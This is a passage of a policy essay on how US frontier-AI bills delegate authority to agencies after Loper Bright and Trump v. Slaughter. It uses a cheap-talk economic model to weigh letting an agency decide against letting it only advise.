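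There is a reasonable case for doing that. Commerce's June restrictions on two Anthropic models lasted eighteen days. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order of that length could begin and end without any judge reviewing its evidence. In the Pentagon case, officials claimed that Anthropic could disable its model remotely, then dropped the claim after the company answered it in court. Judges also handle technical evidence in merger cases, since the Justice Department cannot block a merger without asking a court.

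A court can order merged companies to separate, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have copied them. The developer loses some weeks of sales if an order is mistaken, whereas wrongly refusing one could lead to many deaths. It therefore seems better to let the agency act first in a real emergency. The FRONTIER Act could still offer court review within a week or two of a provisional order. That would preserve most of the speed and make it harder for an administration to use a short order to punish a company it disliked.

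Anthropic seemed to prefer a stronger government role earlier in the year. Quartz (2026) reported that the company's June framework called for giving the government legal authority to block or delay dangerous deployments. The framework also covered AI-accelerated AI development, which is not among the three scenarios reported from the October draft. Anthropic and its rivals would be subject to any such law, so they have an interest in how hard it is to use. Congress therefore has reason to test the argument for prior court approval against the views of people with less at stake, though the companies' interest doesn't make the argument wrong.

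### Clauses that a court would respect

Several clauses in these bills expressly leave a decision to the agency, which is the safest form of delegation after *Loper Bright*. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would set thresholds at the level "the Under Secretary determines is best calculated" to include dangerous models and exclude the rest, so a judge could not substitute another number. The Kill Switch Act measures computing by its market price "as determined by the Secretary". The AI Incident Reporting Act would let Commerce determine which models the act covers, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026).

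Express delegation can still be too narrow. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary "may by regulation increase" the thresholds but, as *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out, could never lower them. Yet the bill directs the Under Secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which let developers build equally dangerous models with less computation. If the best threshold became 10²⁵, the figure in Anthropic's June framework, only Congress could adopt it. The sponsors may have wanted to stop an agency from gradually extending its reach to small companies. They could do that and still allow for better algorithms by letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold, but no lower than a fixed minimum.

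The bill also only partly succeeds in covering fine-tuned copies. Developers must publish a report before or when they deploy a frontier model that is "new" or includes a "substantial modification". The Under Secretary is to write rules "establishing criteria for determining whether" a change is substantial, which is close to an express power to define the term. But the bill already defines it as a significant change in "how such model is deployed". A developer that retrained a model and deployed it exactly as before could argue that the rules cannot cover it. Commerce would then have to show that the retrained copy was "new", a word that the bill neither defines nor tells anyone to define. The section on emergency orders avoids this problem by providing that an order also covers fine-tuned copies unless the order states otherwise.

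A more serious problem is that the bill doesn't make clear whether Commerce can require ordinary safety fixes. If an auditor finds a developer's precautions inadequate and recommends "corrective action", the developer must explain in writing what it has done or intends to do. The bill has no separate penalty for declining to make the fix, but it requires the Under Secretary to make rules about "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Commerce could argue that this lets it compel developers to fix problems, since elsewhere in the bill "corrective action" refers to what developers do. Developers could answer that the clause is in a subsection about overseeing auditors, and that only auditors have licenses to lose. Under Chevron deference, Commerce would probably have won. Now a court would choose the better reading, and its choice would determine whether Commerce can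 require anything of a careless developer outside an emergency.

The word "imminent" could cause a similar dispute. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". If a model might enable an attack two years from now, Commerce could say the risk is already present even though the attack is not. The developer would reply that "imminent" must mean the catastrophe is close. Commerce has the stronger argument because a statutory definition usually controls. Congress could settle this by stating whether the harm or only the risk has to be near.

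Commerce could not settle most of these questions by rule, because the bill lets it make rules only on listed subjects. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes this power as "narrow". Adding a general power to make rules needed to carry out the act would let Commerce fill in more details, though courts would still decide how far that power extended. The bill also contains a drafting mistake. Its definitions are numbered, but the clauses that delegate power refer to them by letter, so the power to raise the computing threshold applies to a "subsection (l)" that doesn't exist. A judge would probably read this as the twelfth definition, but correcting the reference would prevent a challenger from arguing otherwise.

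The clause on state law bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in certain areas of catastrophic risk: public disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's summary says the clause is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. California could argue that duties already in force are not "new". But the clause bans enforcing laws as well as adopting them, which suggests that it covers existing duties too, and a court would decide the question without deferring to Commerce. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and apply general laws.

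### Whether rulemaking is too slow

A good delegation is of limited use if the agency acts on it too slowly. Commerce never finished the reporting rule it proposed in 2024. The FRONTIER Act would give Commerce 180 days to write rules on safety frameworks, auditors and modifications, all through notice and comment. The Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security 90 days and require it to start again every year.

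These deadlines look optimistic. The FRONTIER Act creates the Under Secretary's position in one line of its definitions and funds the office only through fees "sufficient to offset" the cost of registering developers. (After *Consumers' Research*, a court would probably read "sufficient" as limiting those fees too.) If the office rushed, it might fail to answer a serious comment and lose in court, as the EPA did over its air pollution rule. If it missed a deadline, someone could sue to make it act, but the lawsuit would also take time.

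The delay would matter more because the bill would displace state laws as soon as it took effect but give large developers a year to publish their federal safety frameworks. During that year, California might be unable to enforce its own rules on the subject. *Congress moves at tech pace* says courts might also strike down the federal law, and calls displacing named state laws in those circumstances "a bold bet". Congress could reduce both risks by keeping each state law in force until the matching federal duty begins.

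The bill avoids some of the delay by setting the 10²⁶ threshold itself, so the act would cover the largest models without waiting for a rule. Emergency orders apply to particular developers, so Commerce could issue them without notice and comment. Auditors would set out the technical tests in their plans, which must explain how their methods will "keep pace with" changes in technology. This is another bounded delegation, but developers choose their own auditors and might prefer a lenient one. Commerce would have to revoke an auditor's license if models the auditor had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the auditor had caught the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

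Congress could also speed up rulemaking. The good cause exception would already cover a documented emergency, but Congress could let any threshold change take effect immediately and require Commerce to take comments afterward, as BIS did with its January 2025 framework. To prevent the sudden reversals that followed that rule, Congress could limit each change to a set range and make it expire after a year unless Commerce completed the normal rulemaking process.

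The current bill does nearly the opposite, because a new threshold could not take effect until 180 days after Commerce published it. Commerce could only raise the thresholds, so the delay would keep companies under the law for six months after Commerce had decided they should no longer be covered. A waiting period makes sense when companies need to prepare for new duties, but raising a threshold creates no new duties.

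### The White House accord

The administration has meanwhile obtained some of the same precautions by agreement. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. According to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

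The accord requires no delegation from Congress because the companies agreed to it voluntarily. It is also much faster than the FRONTIER Act would be. Under the bill, Commerce would first have to write the licensing rules. The largest developers would then have up to a year to hire an auditor after Commerce licensed the first one able to take them on. The accord's deadline for hiring auditors is about three months after the signing, though this is a month before the standards are due.

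The drawback of that speed is that nobody can enforce the commitments as law. The accord applies only to companies that sign it, and they can withdraw. The government can still put pressure on a company that leaves, through government contracts or export controls, but Congress granted those powers for other purposes. The FTC might be able to sue a company that falsely told customers it had an outside auditor, but probably not one that openly stopped using an auditor.

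## Letting an agency decide or only asking its advice

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could halt a dangerous AI model, but the new Under Secretary for AI Security, whose office would presumably hold most of the expertise, could only advise. Economists have studied for decades whether a decision-maker who knows less than an expert should ask for advice and then decide, or let the expert decide. If the two want different things, both options have drawbacks, because an expert with the wrong priorities gives misleading advice and makes bad decisions.

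### A model of a biased expert

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) gives the standard account of biased advice. In a simple version, the right action is a number between 0 and 1, every number is equally likely, and only the expert knows which is right. For AI, 0 could mean leaving a model alone and 1 could mean banning it, with increasingly strict safeguards in between. The expert wants a number higher than the right one by a fixed amount, b, and everyone knows b. The loss from a mistake is its square, so an error of 0.2 is four times as bad as an error of 0.1.

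Suppose an agency with a bias, b, of 0.1 advises a judge who wants the right number. If that number is 0.5, the agency wants the judge to choose 0.6. It could report 0.6, but a judge who knows about the bias would subtract 0.1. The agency would then do better to report 0.7, the judge would subtract more, and soon the judge could learn nothing from an exact number.

Crawford and Sobel showed that the expert can still credibly report which of several ranges contains the right number. In this example the two ranges are below 0.3 and above 0.3, and the judge picks the midpoint of whichever range the agency reports, 0.15 or 0.65. If the right number is exactly 0.3, the agency wants 0.4, which is equally far from both midpoints. It prefers 0.15 if the right number is lower and 0.65 if it is higher, so it has no reason to lie.

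The larger the bias, the fewer ranges the expert can credibly distinguish. The maximum, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. The judge's average loss is then:

1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the judge would lose with N equal ranges. The second is the loss added because the bias makes the ranges unequal. In the example, the upper range covers more than twice as much of the scale as the lower one, so the judge learns rather little from a report of "high".

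If the judge lets the agency decide, it always overshoots by b, and the loss is b². *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein 2002) compares delegation with advice and finds that delegation is better unless the conflict is large relative to the decision-maker's uncertainty. The formula shows why in the simple version. If advice conveys anything, N is at least 2, and the second term alone is at least b², the entire loss from delegation.

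The judge could also let the agency choose freely up to a cap of 1 − b. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the loss as b² − (4/3)b³ for any b up to one half, a result it traces to Bengt Holmström's 1977 work. The cap prevents the worst overshooting at the top of the scale, though it makes the action slightly too low when the right number is near 1. No other rule the judge could commit to in advance does better. If b is more than one half, the judge should ignore the agency and choose 0.5.

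| Average loss | b = 0.1 | b = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for advice, then decide | 0.031 | 0.083 |
| Let the agency decide | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Let the agency decide up to 1 − b | 0.009 | 0.054 |

With the smaller bias, asking for advice produces three times the loss of letting the agency decide, and the cap barely matters. With the larger bias, the agency cannot credibly report anything, so the judge picks 0.5. This is slightly better than letting the agency decide without a cap, but a cap of 0.7 is much better than either. Limits therefore matter much more for an agency that Congress only half trusts than for one it mostly trusts.

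### How the options compare with the courts' doctrines

Under Skidmore, the agency's view is a kind of advice that the judge considers before deciding. Chevron deference was closer to full delegation, although courts rejected readings that a statute could not support. The agency's discretion depended on how vague the statute was, and nobody had set the limits of that discretion with the agency's bias in mind. With an express delegation, Congress can set those limits deliberately, as with the cap.

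If this comparison is right, Chevron deference was better than Skidmore weight for agencies with modest biases, and Congress could do better than either by delegating expressly within limits. But the economic model assumes that only the expert knows the right answer, which is much of what Kagan and Roberts disagreed about in *Loper Bright*. That assumption fits Kagan's question about how many aircraft should fly over the Grand Canyon, but it fits less well when the question is what Congress meant by "new model", because a judge may know more about that than the agency does. The argument for letting agencies decide is therefore strongest on questions of fact and policy, where courts still defer to them.

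Dessein also found that keeping a veto over the expert's choice usually makes the decision-maker worse off, unless the conflict between their interests is extreme. Anthropic's draft bill would give judges something like a veto, because Commerce could stop a model only with a court's approval. An agency that expects a refusal might ask for less than it thinks necessary, or wait until the danger is obvious. The draft makes more sense if Commerce's bias could be extreme, and the government's actions against Anthropic earlier this year gave the company some reason to worry about that.

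### Evidence that a judge can check

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the expert can say anything without penalty, and nobody can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts this with models in which people can withhold information but cannot lie about it. Lawsuits are often closer to the second kind of model. A developer with reassuring test results will produce them, and a judge can be suspicious of one that doesn't. In the Pentagon case, the claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off remotely did not hold up against the company's sworn statements.

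Such evidence would have to be very good to make up for the weakness of advice. Suppose b is 0.1, and the judge learns the right number from the evidence in a randomly chosen share of cases and has only the agency's advice in the rest. That share would have to be about two thirds for advice to be as good as delegation.

Evidence might settle many disputes about whether a developer can access a customer's computers. It is much less likely to settle whether a model would help amateurs build a weapon that no amateur has yet built. Litigation also requires someone who has the evidence, a reason to produce it and a right to sue. If an agency clears a dangerous model to please its developer, neither the agency nor the developer will want to publicize the bad test results, and the people at risk usually lack standing to sue.

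The economic model also assumes that the judge wants the right number. Studies of how far judges follow their politics are inconclusive, but judges probably have some leanings about regulation. Suppose the agency still wants 0.1 too much caution and the judge wants 0.05 too little. The agency's advice becomes less informative because the judge's views are now further from its own, and the judge's leaning adds its own error. The average loss rises from 0.031 to 0.046. A judge who shared the agency's bias exactly would get honest advice but make the same mistake as the agency.

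### Why an adviser might not bother to learn

The discussion so far has covered experts who already know the answer. Real agencies have to find it out, and testing a frontier model takes money, equipment and people whom AI companies would also like to hire. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole argued in 1997 that people put more effort into learning when they have the authority to act on what they learn. In 2007 the political scientists Sean Gailmard and John Patty made a similar argument about civil servants: officials who care about policy will invest in expertise if they have some discretion over policy and enough job security to use that expertise.

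*Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022) describes how advice can break down completely. If an adviser has learned nothing, the decision-maker should ignore the recommendation. But if the decision-maker is going to ignore it, the adviser has no reason to learn anything. Neither can fix this alone. The problem doesn't arise when the expert makes the decision.

The simple model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. With a bias of 0.1, finding out the right number is worth 0.083 to an agency that will make the decision itself, but only 0.053 to one that will advise a judge, even if the judge can tell whether the agency has done the work. With a bias of 0.3, an adviser gains nothing by learning the number, because the judge won't believe its report.

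Tight limits on a decision-maker have a similar drawback. An agency with a bias of 0.3 and a cap of 0.7 gains only 0.021 from learning, because most possible findings would lead it to choose the cap anyway. The cap's low average loss in the table assumes that the agency has already learned the facts. If learning them takes a lot of work, Congress may need to give the agency more discretion than the formula suggests.

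*Loper Bright* probably did limited damage to the incentive to study AI models at agencies that can make rules, because they still decide facts and policy. The incentive problem is more serious for CAISI, because nobody has to act on its test results. It could also affect the Under Secretary's office under the FRONTIER Act. If a Secretary ignored the office's first few assessments, good scientists might reasonably decide to work somewhere else.

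### Where an AI agency's bias would come from

The economic model takes the size and direction of the bias as given, but Congress would have to guess them. Much like the economists, Caputo (2025) argues in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* that agencies know more than Congress and the courts but may depart from their public purpose, either because of internal pressures or because they come to serve the industry they regulate (capture).

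An AI agency would be easy for industry to capture. Only a few companies build frontier models, and the agency would need their help to understand the technology. It would hire from them, and many of its staff could expect to earn more by joining them later. CAISI also faces the risk that a developer who dislikes its results will stop volunteering for tests. Nvidia's reported access to draft export rules suggests what capture might look like, although access does not prove that Commerce put the company's interests first.

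Internal pressures could make an agency too cautious instead. An official who clears a model that then helps kill people will be called before Congress. If the agency delays a model that would have sped up medical research, nobody can identify the patients who died waiting, so nobody is likely to blame the official. Critics have made this complaint about the FDA's drug approvals for decades. It applies less clearly to frontier AI, because Congress might reasonably want extra caution about irreversible disasters, and an agency that shared that preference would not be biased.

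A limit that works against one bias can be useless against the opposite one. *Random Cap* (2026) acknowledges that assuming a constant bias is restrictive, and suggests that if the bias depends on the situation, the best rule may need both upper and lower limits, set partly at random. Congress is unlikely to set legal limits at random, but it could easily set both a ceiling and a floor. If it knew that the bias was 0.3 but didn't know its direction, it could let the agency choose anything from 0.3 to 0.7. In the simple model, an overcautious agency would never want to go below that floor and a lenient one would never want to go above that ceiling, so the limit the agency didn't need would not affect its choice.

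The FRONTIER Act limits the agency in only one direction. Its ban on lowering the computing threshold restrains an overcautious agency, but a lenient one could keep raising the threshold until the act covered hardly anyone. The agency would have to claim that the new level was "best calculated" to include dangerous models, but the companies it released from the law would have no reason to sue. Congress could prevent this by setting a maximum threshold in the statute, though it would have to revisit that maximum as training runs grew.

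Bias from the president is harder to plan for because its direction can change after an election. The FCC, for example, has repeatedly reversed its position on broadband while the statute stayed the same.

### Trump v. Slaughter

Congress used to protect some agencies from such swings by making their leaders hard to fire. The FTC has five commissioners who serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Its statute let the president remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the Supreme Court upheld that provision after President Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative commissioner. Courts at first applied the ruling broadly to other multimember boards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections*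 (2026).

In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of any of the listed failings. Slaughter sued, and a federal judge ruled for her. On June 29, 2026, six Supreme Court justices ruled for Trump in *Trump v. Slaughter* and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*.

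Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the FTC uses executive power when it writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and takes them to court. The Constitution gives that power to the president, so the people who use it on the president's behalf must be removable at will. He doubted that protecting them from removal had ever produced neutral government by experts. Quoting a 2001 article by Justice Kagan, then a professor, he argued that an agency insulated from the president tends to fall further under Congress's influence.

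Justice Sotomayor dissented, joined by Kagan and Jackson. She argued that some decisions, such as those about nuclear energy, should depend on expertise and judgment as well as on who is in office. Long terms give commissioners time to develop expertise, and the limit on members from one party forces an agency to hear both sides. Both features lose most of their effect if the president can fire any commissioner, and after March 2025 every remaining FTC commissioner was a Republican. She added that presidents already had plenty of influence because they choose the chair and can use the budget to press for policies they want.

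Justice Gorsuch agreed with Roberts but wrote separately about what might follow. He doubted that the old agencies had been expert. William Humphrey, the FTC commissioner whom Roosevelt fired, seems to have gotten the job largely through loyalty to the Republican party, perhaps helped by his ties to lumber companies hurt by an FTC investigation. Gorsuch added that even technical experts nearly always have to trade off competing values when they make policy.

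But Gorsuch also worried that the president now controls all the powers Congress gave to these agencies, and can use them together. A company that has fallen out of favor and could survive an FCC investigation might not survive one combined with an FTC rule against one of its main business practices and a prosecution for a crime created by another agency. AI companies have particular reason to take this seriously, since the White House, the Pentagon and the Commerce Department all acted against Anthropic within about four months in 2026.

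### An independent adviser or a decision-maker under the president

*Slaughter* has little direct effect on the main AI bills, because they give cabinet secretaries, whom the president could always fire, the power to stop a model. Its main effect is to prevent Congress from creating an AI commission with the independence that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was supposed to have. Sotomayor expects the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to become a purely executive agency too.

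The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve is different, because it follows the tradition of early national banks that presidents did not fully control. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* that, in a separate case the same day, the Court held that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case before firing her. An AI regulator could not claim a history like the Federal Reserve's.

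Roberts suggested another possible exception, which may be more useful for AI. He noted that not every office Congress creates carries executive power, and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". Congress might therefore still be able to protect from presidential removal the leaders of a body that tests AI models and reports to Congress but makes no decisions itself.

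That would add a consideration missing from the simple model, where the expert has the same bias in either role. Suppose independence kept an adviser's bias at 0.1, while presidential control gave a decision-maker a bias of 0.3. The adviser would then be the better choice, with an average loss of 0.031, compared with 0.090 for the decision-maker, or 0.054 for the decision-maker with a well-chosen cap.

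The effect of advice depends on who receives it. A secretary who shares the president's priorities can ignore it. It would be more useful to a judge deciding whether to suspend a model, as in Anthropic's draft, though the judge would lose time in an emergency. Congress could also require the secretary to publish the adviser's findings along with any order. The secretary would still decide, but a court could then ask why an order contradicted the findings.

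### The president's reading of the law

Sixteen months before *Slaughter*, Trump had already tightened control over how agencies interpret statutes. Executive Order 14215, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring Accountability for All Agencies* (2025), makes the legal opinions of the president and the attorney general "controlling on all employees" of the executive branch. No employee may advance a different reading as the government's position in a regulation, in guidance or in court without permission. The order also requires independent agencies to send their significant rules to the White House for review before publishing them, and lets the president's budget office adjust their spending to suit his priorities. (It exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy.)

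Suppose an agency's engineers find that fine-tuned copies of AI models often behave very differently from the originals. The engineers want to treat a copy as a "new model" under the statute, but the attorney general concludes that the term doesn't cover copies. The agency must follow the attorney general's reading, and its lawyers must defend it in court. The engineers can still report how the copies behave, because the controlling opinions are about law, not fact.

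Judges therefore have less reason to give an agency's reading Skidmore weight, because a reading that came from the attorney general may reflect neither careful study nor technical expertise. Judges often won't know where a reading came from, so they may start to discount all of them, including those that engineers worked out. In the economic model, advice is less useful when the recipient can't tell how biased it is.

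*Loper Bright* limits what a president can gain from the order, since judges no longer have to accept an agency's reading of a statute just because it is permissible. *Slaughter* makes the president's control more valuable on facts and policy, where courts still defer. The main protection is the written record. Even if a president tells an agency what to conclude, the agency still has to support the conclusion with evidence and answer serious comments.

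### Whether the government has the experts

An agency deserves deference for its expertise only if it has that expertise. In his 2026 article on the Court and expert agencies, Caputo says the government is shrinking its expert workforce while quickly adopting AI. In February 2025, Trump ordered agency heads to prepare for large-scale layoffs. A rule issued a year later lets the government reclassify career officials who influence policy and then fire them at will. Gorsuch notes in *Slaughter* that the rule covers tens of thousands of additional positions. A scientist who helps set the threshold at which an AI model counts as dangerous could plausibly hold one of these positions.

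Over the same period, agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI and classed 445 of them as high-impact. This shows that many officials now work with AI, but it is poor evidence that the government can regulate it. An office that uses a language model to sort benefit claims learns little about how to test whether a new model can help design a pathogen. The government relies heavily on CAISI's small staff and the intelligence agencies for such tests.

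If Gailmard and Patty are right, less secure jobs will also discourage officials from developing expertise. AI specialists may be a partial exception, since they could easily find work elsewhere if the government fired them. But they could also easily leave, and would have more reason to if they expected the next administration to ignore or fire its experts. Caputo cites work by the law professor Nicholas Bednar on a correlation between agencies' independence and their capability. The correlation doesn't prove that independence causes capability, because Congress may have given more independence to agencies whose work was already technical.

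### Does presidential control make deference democratic?

Kagan's case for deference in *Loper Bright* rested partly on agencies' expertise and partly on the president's accountability to the public. *Slaughter* strengthens the accountability argument but weakens the expertise argument, because officials who depend on the president's approval may adjust their findings to keep it.

Kagan seems to have expected this. When the Court let Trump remove Slaughter temporarily in September 2025, she warned that he might "extinguish the agencies' bipartisanship and independence", as quoted in the BBC's *US Supreme Court ruling lets Trump fire top official on FTC*. Her warning is consistent with her view in *Loper Bright*, where the agencies she wanted courts to defer to were under the president's influence, but some also had protections that limited it. Someone who accepts *Slaughter* can't adopt her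 argument for deference unchanged.

Her argument from democracy is still good for questions of acceptable risk, which tests can't settle. If voters elect a president who promised lighter regulation, it is hard to see why an unelected scientist or judge should have the final say on how much risk to accept. Roberts argued similarly in *Slaughter* that people know whom to blame when the president is responsible.

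This has limits, because voters choose a president on many issues at once, and few will ever have an opinion about a computing threshold. A president may also differ a lot from the average voter. In 2008 the law professor Matthew Stephenson argued that moderately insulating agencies can bring policy closer to what the majority wants, because it evens out the differences between presidents. In the simple model, suppose that half of all presidents want 0.3 too much caution and half want 0.3 too little. They are exactly right on average, but the average loss is still 0.09 because errors in opposite directions don't cancel out. If insulation halved each error, the loss would fall to about 0.023.

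The argument from democracy also doesn't extend to facts, because winning an election doesn't tell a president whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. A court defers to an agency's answer because it assumes that qualified people ran the tests and reported what they found. If a political appointee changed the answer, the court loses that reason to defer, but the judge may have no way of knowing. Congress could help by requiring career scientists to sign a technical assessment and the agency to publish it, with secret material removed, before the secretary decides. The secretary could then openly accept a risk that the scientists had described, but could not easily pretend that they had found none. The scientists might still worry about their jobs, so the requirement would work better if Congress also protected them from being fired for what they reported. *Slaughter* concerned the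 heads of an agency and did not settle how far Congress may protect the staff below them.
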